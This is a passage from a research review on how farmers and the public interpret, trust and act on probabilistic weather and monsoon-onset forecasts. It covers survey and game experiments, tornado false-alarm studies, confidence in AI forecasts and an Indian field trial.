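A service could also flag a forecast as unfamiliar when the weather lies outside the training data, but such weather is hard to detect. In Dubai, neither the wind nor the humidity was unprecedented, but the amount of moisture the wind carried north was, so checking each variable separately would have found nothing. Checking the amount of moisture carried would have flagged the forecast, which turned out to be right. A flag can therefore mean only that nobody has been able to test the model in such conditions.

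A service also can't wait for a single forecast to break the record before raising the flag, because that forecast may underestimate the extreme. GraphCast missed 70% of heat records in 2022. A service with an ensemble could raise the flag when any member breaks the record. For WeatherNext 2, this would have caught at least 83–91% of that year's heat records on the model's grid, but perhaps only about half of those at weather stations. The studies don't show how many false flags the rule would produce. Real records are rare enough for a flag to stand out, since Zhang and colleagues found heat records in about one in 1,100 of the grid squares and times they examined.

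In 2025, Sun and colleagues wrote that researchers still needed to identify warning signs that an AI model is failing. Until a service has such signs, it could report the range of the AI and physics-based ensembles in a flagged week instead of a precise percentage. Aitken and colleagues' guarantee that no farmer loses on average requires calibrated probabilities, and nobody can check calibration for weather that has never happened.

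## Experiments on how people read forecast probabilities

A calibrated probability helps farmers only if they understand what it refers to. Researchers have tested this understanding for about half a century, mostly by asking people in rich countries what "a 30% chance of rain" means. Most people understand the 30% well enough, but they disagree about whether it refers to a share of days, of the area or of the hours in the day.

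### What the 30% refers to

American public forecasts have since 1965 given a probability of rain, which is the chance that a measurable amount will fall at any one point in the forecast area during the stated period. *Misinterpretations of Precipitation Probability Forecasts* (Murphy, Lichtenstein and colleagues, 1980) reports a survey about this probability of 79 people in Eugene, Oregon, most of them college students. Only 39% chose the correct meaning of a 30% forecast, while 56% thought it meant a 30% chance of rain somewhere in the area.

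The researchers also asked about a forecast without a number, "precipitation is likely today", and only 28% knew that it referred to a single point, compared with 39% for the forecast with a number. The sample is too small for this gap to show that numbers help. Some meteorologists had cited errors like these as a reason to drop the numbers, but the results don't suggest that words are clearer. People understood the number itself much better. About 90% answered correctly about an 80% chance of rain, and it made little difference whether the answer mentioned an 80% chance of rain or a 20% chance of none.

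In autumn 2002, Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues asked 750 people in public places in five cities whether a 30% chance of rain tomorrow means rain on 30% of days like tomorrow, for 30% of the time, or in 30% of the region (*A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow*, 2005). About two-thirds of New Yorkers chose days, which is what meteorologists mean. In Amsterdam, Berlin, Milan and Athens, only a fifth to a third did, and the most popular choice was time. A few people thought it meant that 3 out of 10 meteorologists believed it would rain.

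People who had lived with such forecasts for more of their lives were only slightly more likely to choose the correct "days" interpretation, with a correlation of 0.2. Some official explanations were also confusing. The Dutch weather service's website described a 30–70% chance as rain "in some places", which suggests that the percentage is a share of the country. A service that sends farmers a percentage every season shouldn't expect them to learn what it refers to without an explanation.

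The questionnaires may exaggerate the problem, because "30% of days like tomorrow" is an awkward phrase. *Research Guided Recommendations for Communicating Uncertainty and Probabilities* (Ripberger, Bell and colleagues, 2020) describes a later experiment in which the vast majority chose the correct answer when it was worded as "30% of simulations predict rain". That wording would be wrong for India's 2025 messages, though, because the blended probabilities no longer equalled a share of simulations.

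A simpler way to reduce misreadings is to state the chance of no rain alongside the chance of rain. Susan Joslyn, a psychologist at the University of Washington, and her colleagues tested 450 college students, according to Begley's *20% chance of rain, 100% chance of innumeracy*. In one experiment, some students saw only the chance of rain, others also saw the chance of no rain, and a third group saw a pie chart. Overall, 52% interpreted the forecast correctly, and errors were less likely when the forecast included the chance of no rain, according to Live Science's *Rainy Weather Forecasts Misunderstood by Many*.

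Gigerenzer and colleagues also asked how high the chance of rain would have to be before people took an umbrella. The average was 56% among people who read the probability as a share of days, 54% among those who read it as a share of time and 51% among those who read it as a share of the region, so the misreading hardly affected that decision. It could matter more for sowing. Suppose the dryland farmer in the earlier worked example, who should wait when the chance of a false onset is above 25%, hears of a "30% chance of a long dry spell". If the farmer thinks that 30% of the fields in the district will dry out, and can't tell which, the chance for any one field is still 30% and the farmer correctly waits. A farmer who thinks the month will be dry 30% of the time will see nothing unusual and sow, which costs 200 rupees an acre more on average. A farmer who takes 30% as the chance of a dry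 spell somewhere in the district will also sow, because the chance for their own field would then be much smaller.

People may also disagree about what counts as monsoon onset. Aitken and colleagues report that in focus groups before the 2025 Indian programme, farmers generally didn't regard rain in April or May as monsoon rain, even when no damaging dry spell followed. The forecasters had been using a definition that could count such rain as onset, and they changed it to exclude any rain before the monsoon reached Kerala.

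### Taking a range for a single outcome

People sometimes mistake a probability or a range in a forecast for a definite amount of something, and so don't notice that the forecast is uncertain. Joslyn and Savelli call this the deterministic construal error in *Visualizing Uncertainty for Non-Expert End Users*. For example, someone who reads "30%" as rain for 30% of the day is assuming that rain is certain.

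Two researchers discovered by accident that people can mistake a forecast's uncertainty range for the day's high and low temperatures. They had shown participants a forecast temperature with a bracket that had an 80% chance of containing the actual temperature. Although a prominent key explained each number, 36% of participants took the top of the bracket for the day's high and the bottom for the night's low. Some of them then made worse decisions about whether to issue a frost or heat warning.

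The researchers drew the bracket with broken lines, blurred its ends, moved the key inside the forecast and added a separate line joining the day's high to the night's low, but about as many people made the error with each redesign. Some people made it even when the forecast was one temperature with a plus-or-minus figure. When the researchers replaced the picture with words and numbers, 94% identified the high and low correctly.

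Joslyn and Savelli think people adopt the simplest meaning that fits what they are used to seeing. Weather websites often show a daily high and low, so people read the forecast as a high and a low. If they are right, how farmers misread a forecast should depend on the forecasts they usually receive. A farmer used to messages about when rain will start and stop could take "12 to 24 June", meant as the range of likely onset dates, to mean that it will rain from the 12th to the 24th.

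Some experts make the same error, which matters because farmers often get their forecasts through an adviser. In one study that the pair describe, a third of professional weather forecasters thought that stronger colours on a map of the chance of rain meant heavier rain. In another, almost half of a group of specialists, some of them from agriculture, thought that an area marked with a probability of near-normal temperatures would have normal temperatures.

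People expect some error even when a forecast gives only a single number. Joslyn and Savelli asked people for the highest and lowest temperatures that wouldn't surprise them. Those who had seen only one forecast temperature gave a wider range than those who had seen the 80% range. A farmer who receives "rain on the 14th" will probably allow for some error, but has to guess how much.

Most experiments would miss the construal error, in which people mistake a display of uncertainty for a definite quantity, because the researchers tell participants that a picture shows uncertainty before asking about it. A farmer who gets a forecast by text message isn't told this. Joslyn and Savelli recommend starting with an open question about what the forecast means and showing each person only one format.

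### "Likely" and "possible"

Words such as "likely" tell people that a forecast is uncertain, but not how uncertain. Joslyn and Savelli cite older experiments in which people took "likely" to mean anything from 50% to 99%. Answers for "possible" clustered near 5% and 55%.

Suppose a service sends the message "a false onset is possible" to the dryland farmer and to the irrigated farmer, whose threshold for waiting is 50%. Both will sow if they take "possible" to mean a 5% chance, and both will wait if they take it to mean 55%. Their decisions would depend on how they interpreted "possible", regardless of whether they owned a pump.

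The meaning of a probability phrase also changes with the event. In an example from Ripberger and colleagues, a person who takes a "slight chance" of showers to mean 1–5% will probably take a "slight chance" of a hurricane to mean 10–15%. Words for small chances are especially easy to misunderstand. Forecasters may call something "improbable" when they mean a 10–20% chance, but people often use the word for things that almost never happen.

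Putting the number beside the word reduces these differences, as in "storms are possible (20% to 30% chance)". A separate glossary is less reliable, because readers often ignore it. *Verbal Probabilities* (2019) describes an online experiment with 924 people that compared four ways of combining words and numbers. Ripberger and colleagues cite it among the evidence for placing the number in or next to the phrase.

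Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, found that verbal probabilities convey an implied recommendation more clearly than they convey the probability, while numbers do the reverse. A farmer may well hear "the rains are unlikely to start this week" as "don't sow yet". Verbal forecasts therefore suit a ministry that wants to give advice, but not one that wants farmers to weigh the odds against their own costs.

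### Percentages, frequencies and pictures

In a review written for American weather forecasters, Ripberger and colleagues identified 327 studies, from weather, health and other fields, that tested how probability information affects people's decisions. Nearly all the studies that compared simple probabilistic forecasts with deterministic ones found that the probabilities led to better decisions, more trust or better understanding. The table summarises the review's findings on formats.

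| Format | What the review found | Caution |
|---|---|---|
| Words alone | People give the same word very different numbers | Vague terms such as "there is a chance" are the worst |
| Words with a number | People interpret the words more accurately, and many prefer this format | Put the number first if understanding it matters most |
| Percentage | People generally understand it better than words alone | People often misread very small percentages |
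| Frequency, such as "1 in 5" | No consistent advantage over percentages | "1 in 5" can feel riskier than "20 in 100" |
| Pictures | Rows of icons can help people who struggle with numbers | Pictures need labels, and bar charts can mislead |

The review recommends percentages where possible, but many health researchers prefer frequencies. *Beyond Fracture Probability*, a paper on explaining the risk of broken bones to patients, concludes that statements such as "30 out of 100 people like you" are consistently easier to understand than percentages.

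The disagreement may come partly from differences in the tasks. Some of the strongest results for frequencies and icons come from hard problems, such as combining the accuracy of a medical test with how common the disease is. A farmer who is given the probability of a single event doesn't have to do such a calculation. Frequencies also usually come with a description of what the number refers to ("people like you"), which bare percentages lack. Ripberger and colleagues cite a study in which most of the advantage of frequencies disappeared when both formats included this information. "A 30% chance" may therefore work about as well as "3 in 10" if the message also explains what the 30% refers to.

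For monsoon onset, that is difficult. "The rains will start this week in 3 years out of 10" sounds like a statement about past years. In the earlier example from near 18°N, the 42% chance applies only to years when the rains have not come by 26 June. Without that condition, "42 years out of 100" would be false, and a farmer who remembers past seasons might notice. "In years like this one, when the rains have not yet come" is accurate but takes up much of a text message.

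Showing people probabilities doesn't always help. Joslyn and Savelli describe two experiments in which maps of tornado probability led people to take more protective action than an ordinary warning area did, but only where the chance of a tornado was above about 50–60%. At lower probabilities, people responded much as they did to the ordinary warning. The dryland farmer's threshold of 25% is in this lower range, but the result may not apply to monsoon forecasts, because a tornado warning already urges people to act and a monsoon forecast does not.

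Simplifying a forecast message can also make it less accurate. A service might calculate a probability for each of the next 30 days and then send only the middle date. *Can we create a 'race to the top' for weather forecasts* (2026) notes that a single date may be easier to understand but can have little or no skill, even when the full set of probabilities is good. It recommends testing the date itself as a forecast and asking services to submit the exact text of their messages for review.

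The recommendations rest on uneven evidence. Ripberger and colleagues rated the studies of verbal probabilities as generally weak. The studies of numerical probabilities were often well-designed experiments, but their participants rarely represented even the American population. The review contains relatively little on how understanding differs between kinds of people. Its selection rules also excluded most qualitative studies, the kind many researchers have done with farmers.

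The 2022 journal version, *Communicating Probability Information in Weather Forecasts*, keeps the main conclusions that ordinary people can use probabilities if forecasters present them well, and that using them generally improves people's decisions. A broader review of reviews, Craig (2025), in *Communicating Uncertain Climate Futures*, found that most of those reviews concerned health and that most studies were North American or European.

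### Games and workshops in Zimbabwe

In Zimbabwe, some advisers doubted that farmers could use probabilities. Forecasters could give only the chances of a wet or dry season, and agricultural extension officers turned these into definite predictions to avoid confusing farmers, according to Patt (2001), in *Understanding uncertainty*. Many farmers had taken the 1997 seasonal forecast to mean that no rain would come, and had acted on it. It isn't clear whether they had misunderstood a probability or had been told definitely that no rain would come.

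Anthony Patt, then at Boston University, and his colleagues tested how subsistence farmers respond to probabilities by having almost 100 of them, from seven communities, bet on a spinning wheel. In one game, the wheel was half red and half green, and a winning bet paid 2 Zimbabwe dollars on red and 3 on green. Green was the better bet however cautious the player was, because it had the same chance of winning and a larger prize. In the first five rounds, almost everyone bet on red at least once. In five more rounds at the end of the session, almost half bet only on green, including nearly 60% of the women and just over 30% of the men.

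In another game, the wheel was divided into "good rains" and "drought", and farmers bet by choosing a crop. Maize paid 5 dollars in good rains and nothing in a drought, while millet paid 3 dollars in good rains and 2 in a drought. If p is the chance of good rains, maize earns 5p on average and millet earns 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p, so maize earns more on average when p is above 50%. The researchers changed the sizes of the two areas over ten rounds, and the farmers changed their crop choices in response.

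Joslyn and Savelli cite this work as evidence that people with little formal schooling can understand probabilities in practice. In the games, the farmers could see the odds on the wheel and watched the outcome after every bet. The results show that they could act on a chance once they had grasped it, and that practice helped. Farmers who receive "a 30% chance" in a text message get no such practice and can check the forecast against only one season a year, so the games don't show how well they would understand it.

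Workshops try to provide that explanation. Patt's team later held short workshops before planting for randomly chosen farmers in several Zimbabwean villages, explaining the government's forecast, why it was uncertain and ways to plant in response, as Raloff reported for Science News. Farmers who attended were more likely to use the forecasts successfully. Munodawafa, Murew and colleagues (2014) describe similar meetings in two other districts, Lower Gweru and Lupane, where farmers had been unable to use seasonal forecasts partly because they couldn't interpret them. The meetings began soon after the forecasts came out each September, and the researchers also asked farmers for their own predictions of the season.

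A workshop combines an explanation of probability with planting advice, time for questions and a chance to meet the people who produce the forecast. Any of these could cause an improvement, so the workshops don't show that a clearer explanation in a message would work as well.

### Tests of messages with Indian farmers

Researchers in India have begun to test messages closer to those that services send by phone. The non-profit Precision Development (PxD) held interviews and focus groups with coffee farmers, then ran decision games with 1,212 coffee farmers, as PxD's *Customized Weather Forecasts for Improved Farmer Decision Making* describes. In each of several rounds, the farmers received a probabilistic forecast, chose what to do, and then saw the game's weather.

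*Weathering Climate Change* also found that briefly training some farmers to interpret probabilities had only a limited effect on their decisions. A false alarm in an earlier round did affect later choices, which is a matter of trust as much as understanding. The Zimbabwean farmers improved over a whole session of betting, so repeated practice may teach people more than a short explanation. However, the two studies used different games with different farmers, and neither compared practice with explanation.

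The clearest comparison of wordings comes from PxD's telephone service for coffee growers in Karnataka, which began sending five-day rain forecasts in April 2024. *Digital delivery of weather forecasts to millions of farmers* reports that PxD randomly assigned farmers to different kinds of recorded message. One kind announced "a 60% chance of 1 inch or more rain" and gave the median amount, 1.3 inches. Another said that 1.3 inches was expected. Farmers who heard the probability had more precise expectations that were closer to the forecast, and they trusted the forecasts more.

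PxD's result is encouraging because the farmers heard the messages by phone and had real crops in the field. But PxD runs the service, and its summary doesn't include figures for the improvement. The probabilistic message also contained two numbers while the other message contained only one, so the benefit may come from the extra information about rainfall rather than the percentage. PxD doesn't say the forecasts came from an AI weather model.

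Asking farmers their opinion of a forecast is a poor substitute for testing whether they understand it. In PxD's 2024 pilot, which sent monsoon forecasts by text message, 90% of 339 surveyed farmers found the information useful for planting decisions. Joslyn and Savelli cite a study of climate graphics in which how well people thought they understood a graphic was almost unrelated to how well they actually understood it.

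Charts made for farmers also need to be checked for possible misreadings. *DROP app*, a paper on a forecasting app for farmers, describes pie charts that show how many local farmers predicted each level of rain. On one day, 6 of 12 expected low rain, 3 medium and 3 high. On this chart, "50%" means that half the farmers expected low rain, but it would be wrong to read an ordinary weather forecast that way. The chart also doesn't show that low rain follows half the time when 6 of 12 farmers predict it.

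### From students to farmers

Some American students and some passers-by in four European cities were confused about what a forecast percentage refers to, so some farmers probably will be too. Farmers' particular mistakes will differ, because they depend on habit. New Yorkers and Athenians gave different answers to the same question, and farmers in Odisha may well give others. A forecast service can use the same method of asking people what they think a message means, but it can't assume that the same percentage of farmers will misunderstand it.

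Education seems to matter less than critics feared. Joslyn and Savelli report that numerical forecasts helped Americans with no more than a high-school education as much as they helped graduates. Those participants could read the forecast at their own pace, but a farmer who can't read has to remember a recorded message, which may include a percentage, an amount and a date. Translation adds another difficulty, because the 50–99% range is for the English word "likely" and researchers would have to measure the equivalent words in Marathi or Odia separately.

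Participants in most of the rich-country experiments also had little at stake. A student who misjudges an imaginary frost warning loses at most a small payment, while a farmer who misjudges a dry spell can lose their seed. The farmer has more reason to think carefully, but also more reason to let fear or debt outweigh the forecast probability. An experiment that tests only understanding can't show which effect is stronger.

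PxD's *Monsoon Onset Forecast Dissemination to Farmers in India* describes a trial in Odisha among farmers who received AI forecasts through the 2025 monsoon programme. The state government randomly chose 57 administrative blocks to receive voice calls as well as the national text messages, while about 60 other blocks received only the texts. Surveyors then phoned 2,058 farmers across the two groups. Harigaya (2025), *Experimental study of Monsoon Onset Forecast Dissemination (Round 1)*, lists farmers' expected onset dates and their understanding of probability among the trial's registered measures. The comparison can show whether hearing a forecast as well as reading it improves understanding, but not whether "30%" is clearer than "3 in 10".

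## Experiments on trust after right and wrong forecasts

A farmer who understands what a 30% chance of a dry spell means still has to decide whether to believe the forecast, and will probably judge it partly by how earlier forecasts turned out. Psychologists have studied this with games in which people act on a long series of forecasts and see the result of each. Other researchers have compared places where false alarms are common with places where they are rare. The participants in both kinds of study were Americans, not farmers in poor countries, and none of the forecasts came from AI.

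### Salting roads with and without a probability

In *Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error*, Joslyn and LeClerc (2012) had students manage a company that keeps a town's roads free of ice over 120 simulated winter nights. Salting the roads cost $1,000 in game money. Not salting cost nothing unless the temperature fell to freezing, which brought a $6,000 fine. By the cost-loss rule, a student should salt whenever the chance of freezing is about 17% or more. LeClerc (2014) describes the experiments in detail in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*.

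Everyone saw a forecast of the night's lowest temperature. One group saw nothing else. Two also saw a calibrated chance of freezing, one as a percentage and the other as a number of "days like this" out of 100. A fourth group saw advice from a computer aid that applied the 17% rule without showing the chance. The temperature forecasts were off by an average of 3.3°F on half the nights and by twice that on the other half. For the 150 students who had the smaller errors first, the table shows how much more each group's choices cost per night, on average, than the best possible choices.

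| What the student saw | Extra cost, smaller errors | Extra cost, doubled errors | Trust (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature only | $140 | $521 | 2.14 |
| Temperature and advice | $127 | $459 | 2.21 |
| Temperature and percentage | $91 | $355 | 2.58 |
| Temperature and days out of 100 | $89 | $320 | 2.82 |

When the errors doubled, the extra cost rose by $382 a night for students who saw only a temperature and by $264 for those who also saw the percent chance of freezing. Seeing the percentage therefore prevented about a third of the increase. Students who saw it also trusted the forecasts more. But trust fell when the errors grew, and the drop was not significantly smaller for students who saw the percentage, so LeClerc's description of probabilities as insulation against distrust goes further than these data support.

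The students earned one real dollar for every $1,000 left above $24,000, the amount they would have had left by salting every night. At the average costs in the table, a student in any group would have earned nothing, and many students ran out of game money before the end. Probabilities improved their decisions, but every group still averaged more than the $1,000 a night that salting cost, even with the smaller errors, so students would have done better on average by ignoring the forecasts and always salting.

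### After a bad start

The other 134 students had the large errors first. They rated their trust at 2.02 during those months and at 2.36 once the forecasts improved. Students who had started with the better forecasts rated the same forecasts at 2.86. Trust therefore recovered less than halfway, and the students who had seen the large errors first also made worse decisions with the better forecasts. Among them, seeing probabilities made no significant difference. Discouragement may explain some of this, because they had also lost a lot of game money by then.

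If farmers react in the same way, a service's first season matters more than later ones, and sending probabilities won't restore trust in a service that starts badly. India's 2025 programme was fortunate that its models predicted that year's long pause in the monsoon.

### Crying wolf in the laboratory

Students followed the computer aid's advice for an average of three nights, then largely ignored it. Of the 60 nights with smaller errors, the aid recommended salting on 42, and the temperature reached freezing on only 17 of those. Following the advice would save money over the winter, but on most nights it looked wrong. In a second experiment, LeClerc explained to some students how the aid worked and why following it would save money in the long run. Neither explanation significantly raised trust or lowered costs. In a third experiment, students who saw the chance of freezing beside the advice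 did much better than those who saw only a temperature.

A warning service could instead reduce false alarms by warning only when the chance is higher, as Roulston and Smith's model of the villagers and the wolf suggested. LeClerc and Joslyn tested this in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (2015). The fine was now $5,000, so the best cut-off was 20%, but the aid's cut-off varied between students. LeClerc's dissertation gives the number of warnings and false alarms at each cut-off, from which the number of missed freezes can be calculated.

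| Aid advised salting at | Warnings that were false alarms | Freezes missed, out of 18 | Trust, advice only (1 to 6) | Trust, advice and percentage (1 to 6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68% | 0 | 2.29 | 2.38 |
| 20% | 64% | 2 | 2.42 | 2.83 |
| 30% | 60% | 6 | 2.69 | 2.77 |
| 40% | 53% | 11 | 2.57 | 2.94 |

Trust was generally higher when false alarms were fewer, but this cry-wolf effect was small. Raising the cut-off from 20% to 30% did not significantly change trust, decisions or how often students followed the advice. But adding the percentage to the 20% advice cut the average cost from $1,050 a night to $991 and made students follow the advice more often, though the gain in trust was of borderline statistical significance.

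This isn't a strong test of whether fewer false alarms help, because the change from 20% to 30% only reduced them from 64% of warnings to 60%. Reducing them to 53% meant missing 11 of the 18 freezes. Unless forecasts become more accurate, reducing false alarms means missing more events, and a farmer can lose a crop when that happens.

### Tornado warnings

About three-quarters of US tornado warnings in the years before 2015 were false alarms, so researchers have used them to look for a cry-wolf effect outside the laboratory. Simmons and Sutter, in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared deaths and injuries from tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 in areas with different false-alarm ratios. Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015), in *False Alarms and Missed Events*, asked people in a large regional survey how they would respond to a hypothetical warning. Trainor, Nagele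 and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, asked people within a month of a real warning what they had done. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed residents of the south-eastern states.

| Study | Where false alarms really were more common | Where people believed they were more common |
|---|---|---|
| Simmons and Sutter | More deaths and injuries | Not studied |
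| Ripberger and colleagues | People tended to see the warnings as less accurate | Less trust, and less willingness to respond |
| Trainor and colleagues | Fewer people took protective action | No link with action |
| Lim and colleagues | No link with action | More people took protective action |

The largest effect is in the casualty records, where an area one standard deviation above the average in false alarms could expect 12–29% more deaths and 14–32% more injuries. Trainor and colleagues also found that people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to shelter, though they urge caution about the result. Lim and colleagues found no such pattern. Ripberger and colleagues linked people's beliefs about false alarms to less response, while Lim and colleagues linked them to more.

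The studies may disagree partly because they measured different things, and people who say they would shelter may not do so. None of the researchers could assign false alarms at random. Counties with many false alarms may differ from others in ways that also affect who gets hurt, and statistical controls can account only for measured differences.

Trainor and colleagues agree with Lim and colleagues that people are bad at judging how often warnings are wrong. Almost 65% of Trainor's respondents rated the frequency of false alarms in their area at 1 or 2 on a scale where 1 meant "never", although more than half of the warnings in most of the areas were false. People who trusted their local weather providers tended to give lower ratings. A service that asks farmers how often its forecasts have been wrong may therefore learn mostly how much they like it. It would learn more by watching whether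 they change their sowing dates.

A false alarm probably harms a farmer more than a false tornado warning harms a family in Oklahoma. Sheltering takes minutes, but a farmer who waits out a false dry-spell warning loses part of the yield, so farmers may lose patience sooner. In PxD's decision games, Indian coffee farmers changed their later choices after a false alarm. Probabilities might help farmers too. *The impact of probabilistic tornado warnings on risk perceptions and responses* describes two experiments in which people trusted warnings that gave probabilities more than the ordinary warning area.

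### Forecasts labelled as AI

In a Met Office survey of more than 6,000 UK adults, reported in 2026, about 80% said they would be confident making decisions with physics-based forecasts, compared with about 40% for AI forecasts, according to the Met Office's *UK public confidence in AI weather forecasts lags behind existing methods*. TechRadar's *Met Office finds most of us still won't trust an AI weather* reported that 11% were "very confident" in machine-learning forecasts, compared with 30% for physics-based ones.

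Most of the respondents had never knowingly used an AI forecast. The Met Office's *Confidence gap presents a potential challenge for AI weather forecasts* reports that about a fifth said they didn't know how accurate AI forecasts would be, compared with less than 1% for physics-based ones. Edward Pope, who led the study, calls this "rational scepticism" in the absence of direct evidence. An American poll, YouGov's *Weather Forecasts* (2025), found that 28% of adults thought human meteorologists were more reliable, 5% thought algorithms were, and 45% thought the two were equally accurate. "Algorithms" could also describe a physics-based model, so the poll is weak evidence about AI in particular.

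People's survey answers about AI may not predict how they react to a message. *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing* (Hedrih, 2026) reports an experiment in which over 1,500 Americans read messages about public policies. The messages were equally persuasive whether they were labelled as written by AI or by a human expert, even though most participants believed the labels. This is only a hint of how farmers would react to forecasts, because forming an opinion about policy is very different from deciding to sow. A farmer who gets a text from the agriculture ministry may also be judging the ministry, whatever model it used.

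How the service talks may matter more than its label. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024), an experiment with AI advice on detecting lies, called its system "the AI" because earlier research had found that human-like features inflate trust. A voice line that chats with farmers in a warm human voice could likewise gain trust without forecasting any better.

People also need to know when to rely on a forecast less. Trust in a forecast and trust in its stated confidence are different things, and *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024) has participants rate them separately. The road-salting game gives some evidence that a stated chance can help people adjust how much they rely on a forecast. On a set of nights when salting was always the right choice, students who saw only a temperature, with or without advice, salted less often when the forecast errors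 doubled, 58% of the time instead of 63%. Students who saw a chance of freezing salted more often, 72% instead of 64%, because the larger errors had raised the chance. But those probabilities were calibrated, and the same students would presumably have followed an overconfident percentage too and been misled.

### Five ordinary seasons

Farmers can come to trust a forecast service only through the seasons they see, and few of those are extreme. A one-in-twenty-year drought has a 5% chance of happening in any season, so a farmer who watches a service for five seasons has only a 23% chance (1 − 0.95⁵) of seeing how well it forecasts one. The chance passes 50% only after 14 seasons. Neighbours' experience can't make up for this, because they have mostly had the same weather.

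Suppose a farmer thinks a new service is equally likely to be a good one, which warns of 80% of extreme seasons, or a poor one, which warns of 20%, and suppose both kinds do equally well in ordinary seasons. Five ordinary seasons of accurate forecasts should not change the farmer's view, because both kinds were equally likely to produce that record. In a single extreme season, a correct warning would raise the chance that the service is good to 80%, and a missed warning would lower it to 20%.

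A model's accuracy in ordinary seasons is some evidence of how well it forecasts extremes if models that are good at one tend to be good at the other. Sun and colleagues' experiment is a reason not to assume this, because the models they trained without strong cyclones forecast everyday weather about as well as the others.

Quiet seasons also affect how people judge the extreme itself. In research LeClerc reviews, people who experienced a run of outcomes judged a rare event less likely than people who only read its probability did. Another of LeClerc's experiments shows that this can lead to bad decisions even when the forecast is right. Students again salted roads, but one night late in the first month had a chance of 0°F or below. At that temperature, only a special salt costing $2,000 would prevent a $12,000 fine. The table shows the share who bought it.

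| Chance of 0°F or below | Temperature only | Temperature and percentage | Temperature and odds compared with a typical night |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28% | 15% | 41% |
| 17% | 38% | 17% | 65% |
| 24% | 74% | 18% | 91% |
| 31% | 83% | 29% | 91% |

By the rules of the game, the special salt was worth buying at all four levels, although LeClerc counts it as worthwhile only from 17%. The special salt also prevented ordinary ice, which was almost certain that night, so the choice was between the two salts. At a 10% chance, ordinary salt cost $1,000 plus an average of $1,200 in fines, or $2,200 in total, while the special salt cost $2,000.

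Students who saw percentages made the best decisions on the ordinary nights and trusted the forecasts most, but they were the least likely to protect themselves on the extreme night, probably because they read 24% as "it won't happen". Students who saw only a temperature had a forecast of 3°F to react to, which looks alarmingly close to zero. Students who were told how much the odds had risen did best on the extreme night but made worse decisions than the percentage group the rest of the time. A service might therefore keep percentages for ordinary weeks and add a comparison with a normal year, such as "four times as likely as usual", when extreme weather threatens.

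None of these studies measured whether farmers trust an AI forecast too much during an extreme event. The idea that they would is an inference from the road-salting games, from tests in which some AI models predicted ordinary weather well but record-breaking weather badly, and from the rarity of extreme events. The surveys suggest that people who start out sceptical of AI may instead trust its forecasts too little. The same farmers could trust the forecasts too little in their first season and too much by their fifth.

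Weather services already collect some of the data needed to measure trust in forecasts. After a red warning for extreme heat in June 2026, the Met Office surveyed people in the affected area and found that 96% knew about the warning and 97% of those acted on it. A farm service could ask a sample of farmers before each season how much they rely on its forecasts, then phone the same farmers after an extreme forecast to ask what they did. To distinguish overtrust from bad luck, it would also need to keep the exact messages it sent.

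## Field trials: what farmers did with forecasts

Field trials can show whether farmers change their planting because of a forecast, which games and surveys can't. Researchers choose at random which farmers get a forecast, then compare how the groups use their own land and money. *Beliefs, forecasts, and investments* (2025) reports the latest results of Burlig, Jina and colleagues' trial in Telangana, which followed farmers through the 2022 monsoon. The trial's forecast, which didn't come from an AI weather model, proved right.

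### Three groups of villages

The researchers worked in 250 villages in Medak and Mahabubnagar districts, leaving out heavily irrigated villages, where farmers depend less on the monsoon. They randomly chose 100 villages to receive a forecast and 50 to receive insurance against a late monsoon. The other 100, the control group, received neither. About 1,200 households took part. ICRISAT, a crop research institute that farmers in the region know well, helped run the trial, and its involvement made the forecast credible.

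Each household first named the most it would pay for the forecast. The interviewer then opened an envelope containing the actual price, which was zero in 95% of cases, and households that had offered at least that much got the forecast. More than 85% of households got it. The average offer was $1.08, compared with $1.29 for insurance that could pay out about $190. The researchers suggest that farmers may have offered little because neighbours can pass on a forecast for free.

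### A track record in place of a probability

The forecast came from a method developed at the Potsdam Institute that gives a probability for each possible onset date. Interviewers gave farmers a simpler version in May, about 40 days before the rains. They said that the monsoon would probably start between 11 and 19 June, that a dry spell would probably follow from 20 to 29 June, and that farmers should expect continuous rain after that. To explain the uncertainty, they said that the forecast had been within a week of the true start in 37 of the past 50 years, including all of the past 10.

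A track record is easy to understand and doesn't require farmers to interpret a percentage for a single event. But this one covered only the start of the rains, so farmers had no measure of how reliable the dry-spell forecast was. A farmer deciding whether to sow after the first showers needs that most. The 50-year record came from applying the method to past weather, not from forecasts issued at the time.

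The ten-year record may have made the forecast sound too certain, since a farmer who remembered only "all of the past 10" would have expected no errors. A forecast that is right 74% of the time has only about a one in twenty chance of being right ten times in a row, so luck probably contributed to the run unless the method had improved.

### How far beliefs moved

Before giving the forecast, interviewers asked farmers to spread ten beans over the periods of the local farming calendar, each about two weeks long, to show when the 2022 monsoon might start. Six beans on one period meant a 60% chance. The interviewers repeated the exercise in June.

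By then, control farmers' average expected date was about ten days from the actual onset. In the forecast villages the gap was 26% smaller, or about two and a half days. Expectations moved later in all the villages between May and June, and the forecast only limited that shift, so a control group was important for measuring its effect.

Farmers who took the stated record at face value should have shifted their expectations further toward the forecast. If forecast errors follow a bell curve, being within a week 74% of the time implies a typical error of about six days. The spread of the farmers' own beans was about 13 days. Bayes' rule gives more weight to the more precise source, so the forecast would get about 80% of the weight. The farmers closed only about a quarter of the gap between their own expectations and the forecast. Beans are a crude measure, and some households had not taken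 the forecast, but farmers probably trusted it less than its record justified.

### Bad news and good news

The forecast was for an average monsoon, so its effect should depend on what a farmer had expected in May. It was bad news for the optimistic third of farmers, who had expected early rain and a long season, and good news for the pessimistic third, who had expected late rain. The researchers had planned to compare two groups but divided the sample into thirds because about 40% of farmers already expected rain in the forecast period.

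The table compares farmers in forecast villages with control farmers who had similar expectations. Asterisks mark differences that chance alone would produce less than 5% of the time.

| Outcome | Optimistic third (bad news) | Middle third | Pessimistic third (good news) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land cultivated | −22%* | −3% | +21% |
| Spending on seed, fertiliser, labour and other inputs | −9% | −4% | +31%* |
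| Share growing a cash crop, in percentage points | +1.5 | +4.5 | +17* |
| Crop output | −25%* | −16% | +22% |
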